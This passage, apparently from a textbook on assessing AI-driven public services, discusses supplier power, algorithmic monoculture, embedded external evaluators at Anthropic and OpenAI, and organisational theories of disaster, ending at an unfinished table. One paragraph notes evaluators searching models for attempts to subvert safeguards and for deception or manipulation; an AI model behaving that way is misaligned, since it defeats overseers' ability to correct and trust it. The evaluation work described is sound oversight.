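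American due process also involves weighing, although it looks like the best candidate for a fixed limit. In 1970 the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could cut off welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and how far a further safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government, all of which are familiar considerations in safety engineering. The claim that rights may never be traded off is therefore too strong as a description of the law, but this does not give a supplier or benefits manager doing an assessment a court's authority to make the trade-off.

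## Corporate power: when dependence on a supplier becomes a safety problem

A supplier can make such a trade-off without any court's authority. If a welfare agency buys a scoring model with a preset threshold and the contract forbids inspection, the supplier has in effect chosen how many wrong accusations the agency will make.

Corporate power is a company's ability to set the terms on which others build, use, examine or replace a system. A company can have this power without using it and without being large. A firm of twenty people has it over a city if only that firm's software can read the city's case records. A very large company may have little power over a customer who can inspect its product and stop using it.

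### Winning, setting the agenda and shaping wants

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes distinguishes three kinds of power. The most visible is winning an open disagreement, as when an agency asks for a different threshold and the supplier refuses. The second is keeping a question off the agenda. If a tender covers only which scoring model to buy, nobody gets to argue that the agency shouldn't score claimants. Lukes added the third, which is shaping what people want so that no disagreement arises. Officials might come to judge a benefits service by the figures their software happens to report.

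Claims about agendas and wants are hard to test, because anyone can say that contented people have been manipulated. Lukes relied on Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and whose economy it dominated, did not do so until 1962, although the company had hardly needed to lobby. An assessor could similarly compare agencies that depend on a supplier with agencies that don't. Without such a comparison, the assessor is safer relying on documented refusals and omissions.

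AI models may also shape opinion without any company intending it. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, argue that when journalists, officials and citizens all consult a few similarly trained models, their agreement may come from the models' defaults rather than shared evidence. They add that models could instead adapt to each user and harden existing views, and that it is hard to predict which effect will dominate.

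### Two claims about harm

People who call corporate power a safety problem often fail to distinguish two claims. The first is that this power causes other losses. For example, an agency that can't inspect its model will take longer to discover that the model stops the wrong payments. The second is that the power is itself a loss, because people are subject to decisions they cannot contest.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives the best-known philosophical argument for the second claim. Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, a supplier that has set fair thresholds for ten years still dominates claimants if it could change them tomorrow and nobody could object.

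Many claimants would probably prefer an accurate system they can't challenge to a bad one they can. A government department can also have unchecked power over claimants, so they can lose the ability to challenge decisions even when no company is involved. When a company supplies the system, a contract or trade secret may also stop the agency, an ombudsman or a court from examining the decision.

An analyst using STPA should record the two losses separately because they need different evidence. Evidence for the first includes the number of errors and their consequences. The analyst could word the second as "people are subject to decisions that nobody answerable to them can examine or change", and look for evidence of it in the contract and the appeal route. An analyst who rejects Pettit's argument can drop the second loss and still have good reason to examine the supplier.

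### One supplier, one error repeated everywhere

Suppose 100,000 good tenants each apply to the same five landlords, and each landlord's screening software wrongly rejects a good tenant with probability 0.1. If the five systems err independently, all five reject a given tenant with probability 0.1⁵, so about one of the 100,000 tenants is rejected by every landlord. If the landlords all use the same model on the same data, about 10,000 are.

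| Landlords who wrongly reject the person | Five independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 people | 90,000 people |
| One or two | 40,095 | 0 |
| Three or four | 855 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 10,000 |

Each column contains 50,000 wrongful rejections, so testing any one landlord's software would give the same result in both cases. The shared system wrongs far fewer people, but it leaves 10,000 of them with nowhere to live. One landlord's odd criterion does limited harm. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary rule becomes seriously wrong when it is applied so widely that it shuts a person out of a whole part of life.

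Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on one system "algorithmic monoculture", and the tendency of the same people to fail everywhere "outcome homogenisation". Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure the latter as a ratio:

**homogenisation = observed rate of failing everywhere ÷ rate expected if the systems erred independently**

The ratio is 1 for the independent landlords and 10,000 for those who share a model. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, training several models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how the developers adapted it. Two agencies that buy different products built on one foundation model may therefore share fewer errors than a supplier list suggests.

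Separate suppliers can also share errors. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues examined competing commercial services on 11 datasets of text, images and speech. All the services failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When a service improved, it did so mostly on inputs that a competitor already handled correctly. Some of the shared failures must come from inputs that are hard for any system, such as blurred photographs, so a high rate of shared failure doesn't by itself show that a common supplier or dataset is the cause.

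*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four answers to choose from, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying from two suppliers therefore gives less protection than it would if their models' errors were independent.

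In theory, monoculture can have benefits as well as harms. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed that two employers can make worse hires overall by sharing software, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. The employer who hires second must choose from the applicants left over from the same ranking, whereas a separate ranking might identify a good applicant whom the software underrated. But in a later model of a large job market, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found that a shared algorithm matched more applicants with their first choice, although employers hired people they valued less.

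The case against monoculture is stronger for benefits than for a job market with a fixed number of vacancies. In that market, wrongly rejecting one applicant means someone else gets the offer. The state owes benefits to everyone who is entitled, so wrongly rejecting one claimant doesn't free up a place for anyone else.

In an agency's control structure, the supplier sits above the model and sends it updates and default settings. A diagram covering several agencies would show the same company above all of them, as with the opioid risk score that many states buy from one supplier. Sending a faulty update to every customer at once is an unsafe control action. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike did this with ordinary software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, including some in hospitals and airports. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file in under 80 minutes, but staff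 had to repair many of the machines by hand.

A single supplier can also correct an error everywhere at once, and may have more money for testing than five small ones. But if the supplier never learns of successful appeals at one agency, or doesn't warn its other customers, every agency has to discover the same fault for itself.

### Trade secrets and the feedback they cut

Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so the teachers could not check their scores, and the district did not check them either. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. The judge did not order the company to reveal its code. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy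 is to overturn the policy of using it and leave the trade secret intact. The district later settled. On a control structure, secrecy removes the arrow that should carry information from the model to the district, so the district cannot give teachers the information it owes them.

Sometimes no single company has the missing information. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe AI supply chains in which each party usually sees and controls only its own component. In their invented example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines, another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a third model writes the response. The employer receives a formal report, although the employee was only in a passing bad mood. An auditor who tested the finished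 chatbot could see this result but could not tell which component to fix.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access to information that companies normally keep secret. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is not enough because some severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research is an evaluator that now does such work itself.

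Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would get "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four research organisations as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table sets out the terms of three of these arrangements. The terms for METR at Anthropic come mainly from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), those for Apollo from quotations in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and those for Transluce from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

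| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May see** | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, in a four-month pilot | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and selected tests and transcripts, for six weeks |
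| **May publish** | Its findings, with no company veto | Two reports, but nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | A report on released models only |
| **Company may remove** | Material in predefined sensitive categories; Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
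| **May say about the limits** | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something | What it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's protocol also includes disclosure periods, under which it can ask evaluators to delay publication.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, when he too spoke of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the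 company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite answer.

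Even when an assessor has deep access, the public may learn little. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only information in predefined categories. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

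The same project still produced a public disagreement. Anthropic's published risk report had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without the evaluators' access, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's account. They now know that informed people disagree, but they can't check who is right.

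Companies have reasons to redact. Anthropic points out that some of the information could help malicious actors, and a rival could copy a training method. Cotra (2026) replies in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. The two positions are compatible if someone with public authority sees the full evidence. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is not a regulator.

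Payment is another form of dependence. Anthropic has also appointed the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and will itself pay for the work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding product and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better but isn't available yet. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

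The OpenAI agreements concern misbehaving models. For example, Apollo is looking for attempts to subvert safeguards, and Transluce is reviewing tests for deception and manipulation. A welfare agency could copy the form of these agreements, but it would need different records, such as stopped payments broken down by group, successful appeals and every change to the threshold.

### Influence over rules, research and standards

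Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies sit above the supplier in the control structure. They set constraints, and the supplier sends information back to them. Companies have to take part because they know things that officials don't. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reserves "capture" for regulation that an industry intentionally and repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own, so a lobbyist's meeting with a minister doesn't meet the definition.

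The most direct study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They counted how many interviewees named each channel of influence:

| Channel | Interviews (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers get | 9 |
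| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting came first, which fits Lukes's argument that open contests reveal only part of a group's power. The experts worried mainly about weak rules, missing rules, or rules that favour some goals over others. But the study records only what 17 people believed, so it doesn't show that any particular law would have been different without the industry's efforts.

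Companies have considerable opportunity to influence AI research and technical standards. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed et al., 2023) found that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act. About 55% came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society. These standards matter because a supplier that follows them can generally presume that its product meets the law's requirements. The figures don't prove capture, since a committee with many industry members may still write a strict standard.

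Washington State's 2020 law on face recognition is a useful test of the definition of capture. Microsoft supported the bill, and its sponsor in the state senate worked for the company. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted a moratorium, but the law set rules for how agencies could use the technology rather than addressing whether they should use it. Yet the law constrains companies like Microsoft by requiring suppliers to let outsiders test their software for accuracy and for differences between groups. An assessor could reasonably say that Microsoft influenced the agenda without calling that capture.

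### Remedies an agency can write into the design

An agency has most leverage before it signs a contract. The following requirements give it some control over the supplier, and an assessor can test each of them in advance:

| Requirement | What it is for | A test before signing |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract terms:** notice of updates, a right to postpone them, and warnings about faults that other customers find | Stops one error from reaching everyone unnoticed | Read the supplier's last year of changes and see how quickly it told customers about faults |
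| **Audit access** for the agency, regulators and courts | Restores feedback that secrecy cuts | Ask an outside auditor to reproduce a sample of scores |
| **A usable exit:** records and past decisions in a form another supplier can read | Makes a threat to leave believable | Move a few hundred cases to another system and time it |
| **A manual fallback** | Lets the agency stop using a faulty model | Turn the model off for a day and count the decisions staff can make |

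Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithms, and the European Union later based its own model clauses for public buyers on them. The Amsterdam clauses separate the information officials need to explain a decision to a resident from the technical details a supplier may show only to an auditor. This separation answers much of the objection that disclosure would expose trade secrets.

Access is useful only to people who can interpret what they see. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who led the 2023 taxonomy of social impacts and is now policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators need consistent methods and expertise suited to the system. They may also need the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reproduce a test. A small town is unlikely to employ anyone who could use those weights, so several towns might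 have to share an auditor.

Switching suppliers takes longer than the periods set in contracts. The EU's Data Act limits the notice a cloud customer must give to two months and normally requires the provider to complete the move within 30 days. These limits help the agency move its data, but it must still test a new model, set a new threshold and retrain its staff. If a wrongly stopped payment can lead to eviction in eight weeks, a switch that takes a year comes too late to prevent it.

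The manual fallback has to be able to handle the work while the model is off. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 claims a week and can decide 2,200 with its model but only 500 by hand. A two-week shutdown leaves 3,000 claims waiting, which take 15 weeks to clear once the model is back on. A manager who knows this will be reluctant to turn off a model that seems to be making mistakes. The agency could keep more trained staff, or pay urgent claims first and check them later. Either costs money, which the assessor should count as part of the system's price.

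An agency can also use more than one supplier, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose procurement standards that encourage this. Since accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, the agency should first run both suppliers' products on its past cases to see whether their errors affect different people. If they don't, a second contract protects against an outage or a price rise, but does little to prevent wrongful rejections.

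### Competition law and the single system

Critics can object that concentration is a property of the whole market. Competition authorities have data on market shares and the power to break up a company, while an assessor examining one benefits model has neither. A safety assessment that tried to judge the market would duplicate the authorities' work badly.

The objection is right about market shares, but an agency can be dependent on a supplier even in a competitive market. Oliver Williamson described how this happens in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Ten companies may bid for a contract, but once the winner has trained the staff and holds the records, the other nine are no longer realistic alternatives. That market might not violate competition law, but an assessor can still ask how long the agency would need to leave the supplier and what would happen to claimants in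 the meantime.

An agency cannot solve all of these problems alone. If five agencies each chose the same model because it was the most accurate, they would reject the same people, even if each had a good exit plan. Detecting this requires a public register of which agencies use which models and a regulator that compares the agencies' errors. Contracts are even less able to limit a supplier's influence over legislation, though an agency's assessor can record who wrote the standard that the supplier claims to meet.

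## Studying the organisations that build and run AI systems

A contract can give an agency the right to turn off its supplier's model, but a busy manager may never use that right. Whether it protects anyone depends on who hears about problems, what the agency rewards managers for, and what staff have come to see as normal. Sociologists have studied these questions for decades, mostly by reconstructing disasters.

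### Accidents in systems where everyone tries to be safe

In 1979 much of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist Charles Perrow, attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of these failures, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators followed their training in response, which made things worse.

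Perrow traces such accidents to two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that could fail together and about 3.9 million sets of four, far more than its designers could check. The second is tight coupling, where steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow concludes that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident, however hard people try to prevent it. He calls this a "normal" accident because it is built into the system, although it may be very rare.

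Perrow's chart of industries puts welfare agencies among the complex but loosely coupled systems. A caseworker's mistake can sit in a tray for a week, and a colleague may notice it in that time. Automation can remove this slack. Michigan's unemployment system, for example, could turn a mismatch in the records into a fraud finding in about ten days.

Perrow applies his theory to fewer disasters than his readers often do. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tried hard to be safe, and he blames Chernobyl and Fukushima on management. Most of the public AI failures described so far wouldn't qualify either. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because the government used a bad formula and kept using it after tribunals had rejected the results, not because parts of the system interacted in unexpected ways.

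### How NASA came to accept a known defect

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. For years, NASA had been finding O-ring damage after flights, and the night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer had objected to flying in the cold. A presidential commission concluded that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had broken safety rules.

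Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she set out to study Challenger as a case of misconduct but had to abandon the idea. In the thirteenth month, she examined the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that all three had followed NASA's rules. For example, a manager had repeatedly "waived" a constraint on launching, which the commission took to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked one commissioner when he saw it on the booster charts, also appeared on the charts for other parts of the shuttle.

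The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what happened the "normalization of deviance". After a flight, engineers found damage and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, decided the risk was acceptable, and set a limit. When the next flight came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting slightly more damage. The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves produced these risk assessments.

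The process kept going because budget cuts had made trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety an ordinary part of the job, and because information was lost as it moved up the organisation. The lowest review spent a day arguing over thick packs of charts, while the highest spent ten minutes on two pages. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because senior people missed how serious the problem was without anyone having to hide it.

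An assessor who only checked whether NASA followed its rules would therefore have found little wrong, but would have learned more from the history of exceptions. A benefits agency might similarly raise its limit on wrongly stopped payments from 2% to 3% to 5%, each time because the last increase caused no scandal.

Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, objected to this account. After reading Vaughan's draft, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Perrow also disagrees, attributing the Challenger disaster to large, clearly avoidable mistakes. The disagreement affects the remedy because NASA could replace a few managers who gambled, but if the organisation produced the decision, their successors would probably make it again.

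The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 supports Vaughan's argument. Insulating foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to the strikes. A few days after the accident, Vaughan writes, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as a likely cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA had created a headquarters safety office after Challenger, but that safety offices at its field centres still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

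### Organisations that rarely fail

In 1984 three researchers at Berkeley, Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began asking why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts how LaPorte, a political scientist and former Marine pilot, got the team aboard two American aircraft carriers. The team also studied air traffic control, electricity grids and nuclear plants.

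Later researchers summarised the results as five habits of "high-reliability organisations". *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) recommends these habits to people who deploy AI in high-risk settings. The organisations treat small failures as warnings, resist simple explanations, watch day-to-day operations closely, practise improvising, and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it, as when a junior sailor halts landings on an aircraft carrier.

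The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but aircraft, carriers and training also changed in that time, so the habits can't account for the whole drop. The researchers also chose organisations that were already reliable, so they couldn't tell whether the habits prevent accidents without knowing how many organisations had the same habits and failed anyway.

The theories differ most on safeguards. Perrow warns that an extra alarm or backup is another part that can interact with the rest, while high-reliability researchers regard overlapping checks as one reason the organisations they study do well. The theories also differ on control. Perrow argues that tight coupling requires fast orders from the top and complexity requires discretion lower down, and that a system can hardly have both. The Columbia board considered the ability to switch between the two the hallmark of a high-reliability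 organisation. It judged that neither theory fully explained the accident, but used ideas from both.

An assessor doesn't have to choose a winner, because each theory suggests different things to check:

| | Main claim | What to look for at a benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Perrow** | Complexity and tight coupling make some accidents unavoidable | Steps that follow automatically, with no pause in which staff could catch a mistake |
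| **Vaughan** | People come to accept a defect by following normal procedure | Limits that have loosened over time, and warnings that get shorter on their way up |
| **High-reliability research** | Good habits can keep a dangerous system safe | Whether a junior caseworker can stop a payment cut, and what happened the last time one tried |

Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who developed STPA's accident model, on whether safeguards help. Leveson thinks a new control is worth adding if the engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Removing the hazard is better still, since this lowers both the risk and the complexity.

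### Six recurring failures

Kroll and colleagues draw on this research to list six organisational failures that they find in past disasters and again in the AI industry:

| Failure | A past disaster | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor risk perception** | Challenger: the organisation lost sight of the temperatures at which the O-rings were safe | The hospital algorithm that predicted cost in place of illness |
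| **Incentives** | Boeing 737 MAX: under business pressure, the company suppressed safety work on a new subsystem | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers can't veto a launch |
| **Permanent rush** | USS Scorpion: the Navy cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to get it back to sea, and it was later lost | Developers release test versions that others then rely on as infrastructure |
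| **No bad news** | Silicon Valley Bank: a stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, so the risk department changed the model's assumptions | A former Meta employee testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and teenage girls |
| **Safe parts, unsafe system** | Chernobyl: engineers ran the reactor in ways its designers had not intended, and kept poor records of small changes to its control rods | Developers treat filters and benchmark scores as proof that a product is safe |
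| **Passing responsibility down** | Air France 447: the pilots got most of the blame for a crash that began in the interaction between crew and automation | The Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018 |

The list works as a set of prompts, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous each failure is. The AI entries for incentives, rush and safe parts describe general practices rather than specific incidents. The failures also overlap, since Chernobyl appears under three of the paper's six headings.

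A larger problem is that the researchers chose their cases because something had gone wrong. Suppose that ten organisations out of 1,000 have a disaster, and that investigators find a culture of permanent rush at nine of the ten. What this means depends on how common rush is among the other 990:

| | If 600 of the 1,000 are always rushed | If 900 of the 1,000 are always rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters among rushed organisations | 9 in 600 (1.5%) | 9 in 900 (1%) |
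| Disasters among the rest | 1 in 400 (0.25%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| Effect of rush | Six times the risk | None |

A study of the ten disasters would look the same in both situations. Kroll and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that a period without problems doesn't prove that a system has none, but they don't test how often their six conditions occur without causing harm. Perrow makes the same complaint about official inquiries, which blame whatever conditions they find and never visit plants that had the same conditions but no accident.

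Unlike the table, case studies often let investigators trace a cause through documents, for example from the Navy's decision to shorten an overhaul to the specific work its shipyard skipped. This makes it more plausible that rushing contributed to a particular loss, but it doesn't show how much rushing raises the risk in general.

### Why a safety culture can't be installed

Kroll and colleagues warn against responding to such a list by ordering a better culture, citing the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often treat culture like an operating system to install. Culture affects which warnings people feel able to give, but a warning changes nothing unless someone with authority acts on it. NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board found that the agency didn't work this way.

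Appointing an official critic can fail in the same way. In experiments on group decisions, an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when the others know that the dissent isn't sincere. Kroll and colleagues do see value in critics, such as the sociologist on Jatho's STPA team, but only if the critic has independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

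Their best example of a working arrangement comes from the teams that keep large websites running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its budget, the company delays new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually overrule this, but they have to explain themselves afterwards. A benefits agency could similarly agree to suspend automatic benefit cut-offs in any month when more than 20 turn out to be wrong.

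The comparison is imperfect because a company loses money when its website is down, whereas an agency may save money when it wrongly refuses a claim. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with an organisation's interests, regulation or some other outside force has to hold the organisation to its commitment. The agency would therefore be more likely to keep to its limit if an ombudsman could enforce it.

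### The human overseer who takes the blame

Many safety assessments count a person as the last safeguard, such as a doctor who reviews a score or an investigator who confirms a match. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that this person can end up protecting the organisation. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, despite having had only limited control over it. Elish developed the idea from accidents including Three Mile Island and Air France 447. Regulators had certified the aircraft's autopilot, but nobody had certified how pilots and automation worked together, so on paper "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot".

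In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and, several months before the crash, had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

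The remaining safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 accepted a guilty plea to the lesser offence of endangerment.

The case fits Elish's idea only in part. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash, so the driver had some control. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about inattention. This inattention was predictable, because psychologists have known since at least the 1980s that people who only watch a machine gradually stop paying attention. Uber had designed a job that few people can do well for hours at a time, but only the driver was convicted.

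An assessor can test a human safeguard before relying on it by asking what the overseer sees, how much time they have, whether they may overrule the system, and what happens to those who do. If the answers are poor, the analysis should treat the safeguard as absent. It could also list an employee being blamed for a design fault as a separate loss.

### What a fieldworker does

Managers can rarely answer such questions accurately, because they know the procedure better than they know how staff work in practice. In fieldwork, a researcher spends weeks or years watching an organisation at work and talking to the people in it.

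At a benefits agency, a fieldworker would sit beside investigators and write down what was on the screen, what the investigators did next, whom they asked, and what they said when a score surprised them. One day's notes might record that an investigator opened 40 cases, overruled the model in two, and explained that a supervisor had to sign off each time. The fieldworker would then check whether the same thing happened with other investigators, ask the supervisor about it, and compare it with the written rules and the logs. A note becomes evidence when these checks support it, and the fieldworker has to search just as hard for cases that contradict it.

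Vaughan couldn't observe past events, so she applied the same discipline to records. She had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. She took the launch decisions in order and compared what people said later with what they had written at the time. This was how she noticed that the official inquiry was biased, because the commission had called only the seven engineers who opposed the launch, out of the 15 working engineers who discussed it the evening before. She sent her draft to the NASA and contractor staff she had interviewed. Their corrections were mostly minor, which suggests the account was accurate, although people can also approve of an account because it is favourable to them.

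Access is usually the hardest part. Vaughan had her documents only because a presidential commission had forced NASA to hand them over. A study of a working agency needs permission to watch ordinary cases, talk to staff of different ranks without a manager present, read internal documents, and publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI's limits on whom Apollo Research may talk to would rule out most fieldwork. The work also takes time, partly because people behave carefully around a newcomer. In *How to Hunt a Very Reliable Organization*, Rochlin (2011) looks back on fieldwork among air traffic controllers, nuclear plant operators and aircraft carrier crews as a long engagement.

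### Fieldwork on systems in use

The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years observing and interviewing people in the Los Angeles Police Department for a 2017 study of its data systems. One programme gave people points so that officers could concentrate on those with the most. People received five points for a violent criminal record, five for gang membership and one for each contact with the police. Five stops therefore counted as much as a violent record, even if none had uncovered a crime. A high score made further stops more likely, and those raised the score again. The department ended the programme in 2019.

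Lauren Waardenburg and colleagues followed the Dutch police for 31 months as the force introduced software that predicts where crimes will happen. The force had asked intelligence officers to explain the predictions to police managers. These officers couldn't see how the software reached its results, so over time they began to select among its predictions and then to replace some with their own judgement. Managers believed they were following an algorithm when they were partly relying on the officers' judgement. Evaluators would have learned little about where patrols went by testing the software's accuracy.

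Elish studied a tool at Duke University's hospital that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She first studied it during its development, and then with Elizabeth Anne Watkins after it went into use in 2018. Nurses in another part of the hospital watched the tool's display and telephoned emergency doctors, who received no alerts directly from it. The nurses learned when to call, read the patient's chart first, and found tactful ways to question a doctor's plan. The tool's success depended on this labour, which its technical description left out. If the hospital gave those nurses more patients each, the software would perform as before, but patients would wait longer for treatment.

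Work on generative AI in public services is newer and relies mainly on interviews. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) draws on interviews with 39 social workers in British councils that use AI to transcribe and summarise their meetings. Many valued the time the tools saved and the chance to look at the person in front of them. They also described invented content, including a summary that mentioned suicidal thoughts the client had never expressed. Councils expected social workers to catch such errors, but some social workers spent only a few minutes checking. Because they sign the record, social workers could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's errors.

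*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) draws on interviews with civil servants about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It reports that public bodies tend to rely on separate compliance units and one-off approvals, which suit a fixed product better than an agent that needs continuous oversight.

Interviews are quicker than observation and reach more sites, but people's accounts of their work can differ from what they do. A social worker may honestly say that she checks every summary, but an observer might see her paste one in unread at the end of a long day.

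### From field notes to a hazard analysis

Fieldwork can correct an STPA at the points where analysts usually have to guess. Each of the studies above would change a particular part of the analysis:

| What fieldwork found | What it changes | A requirement that could follow |
|---|---|---|
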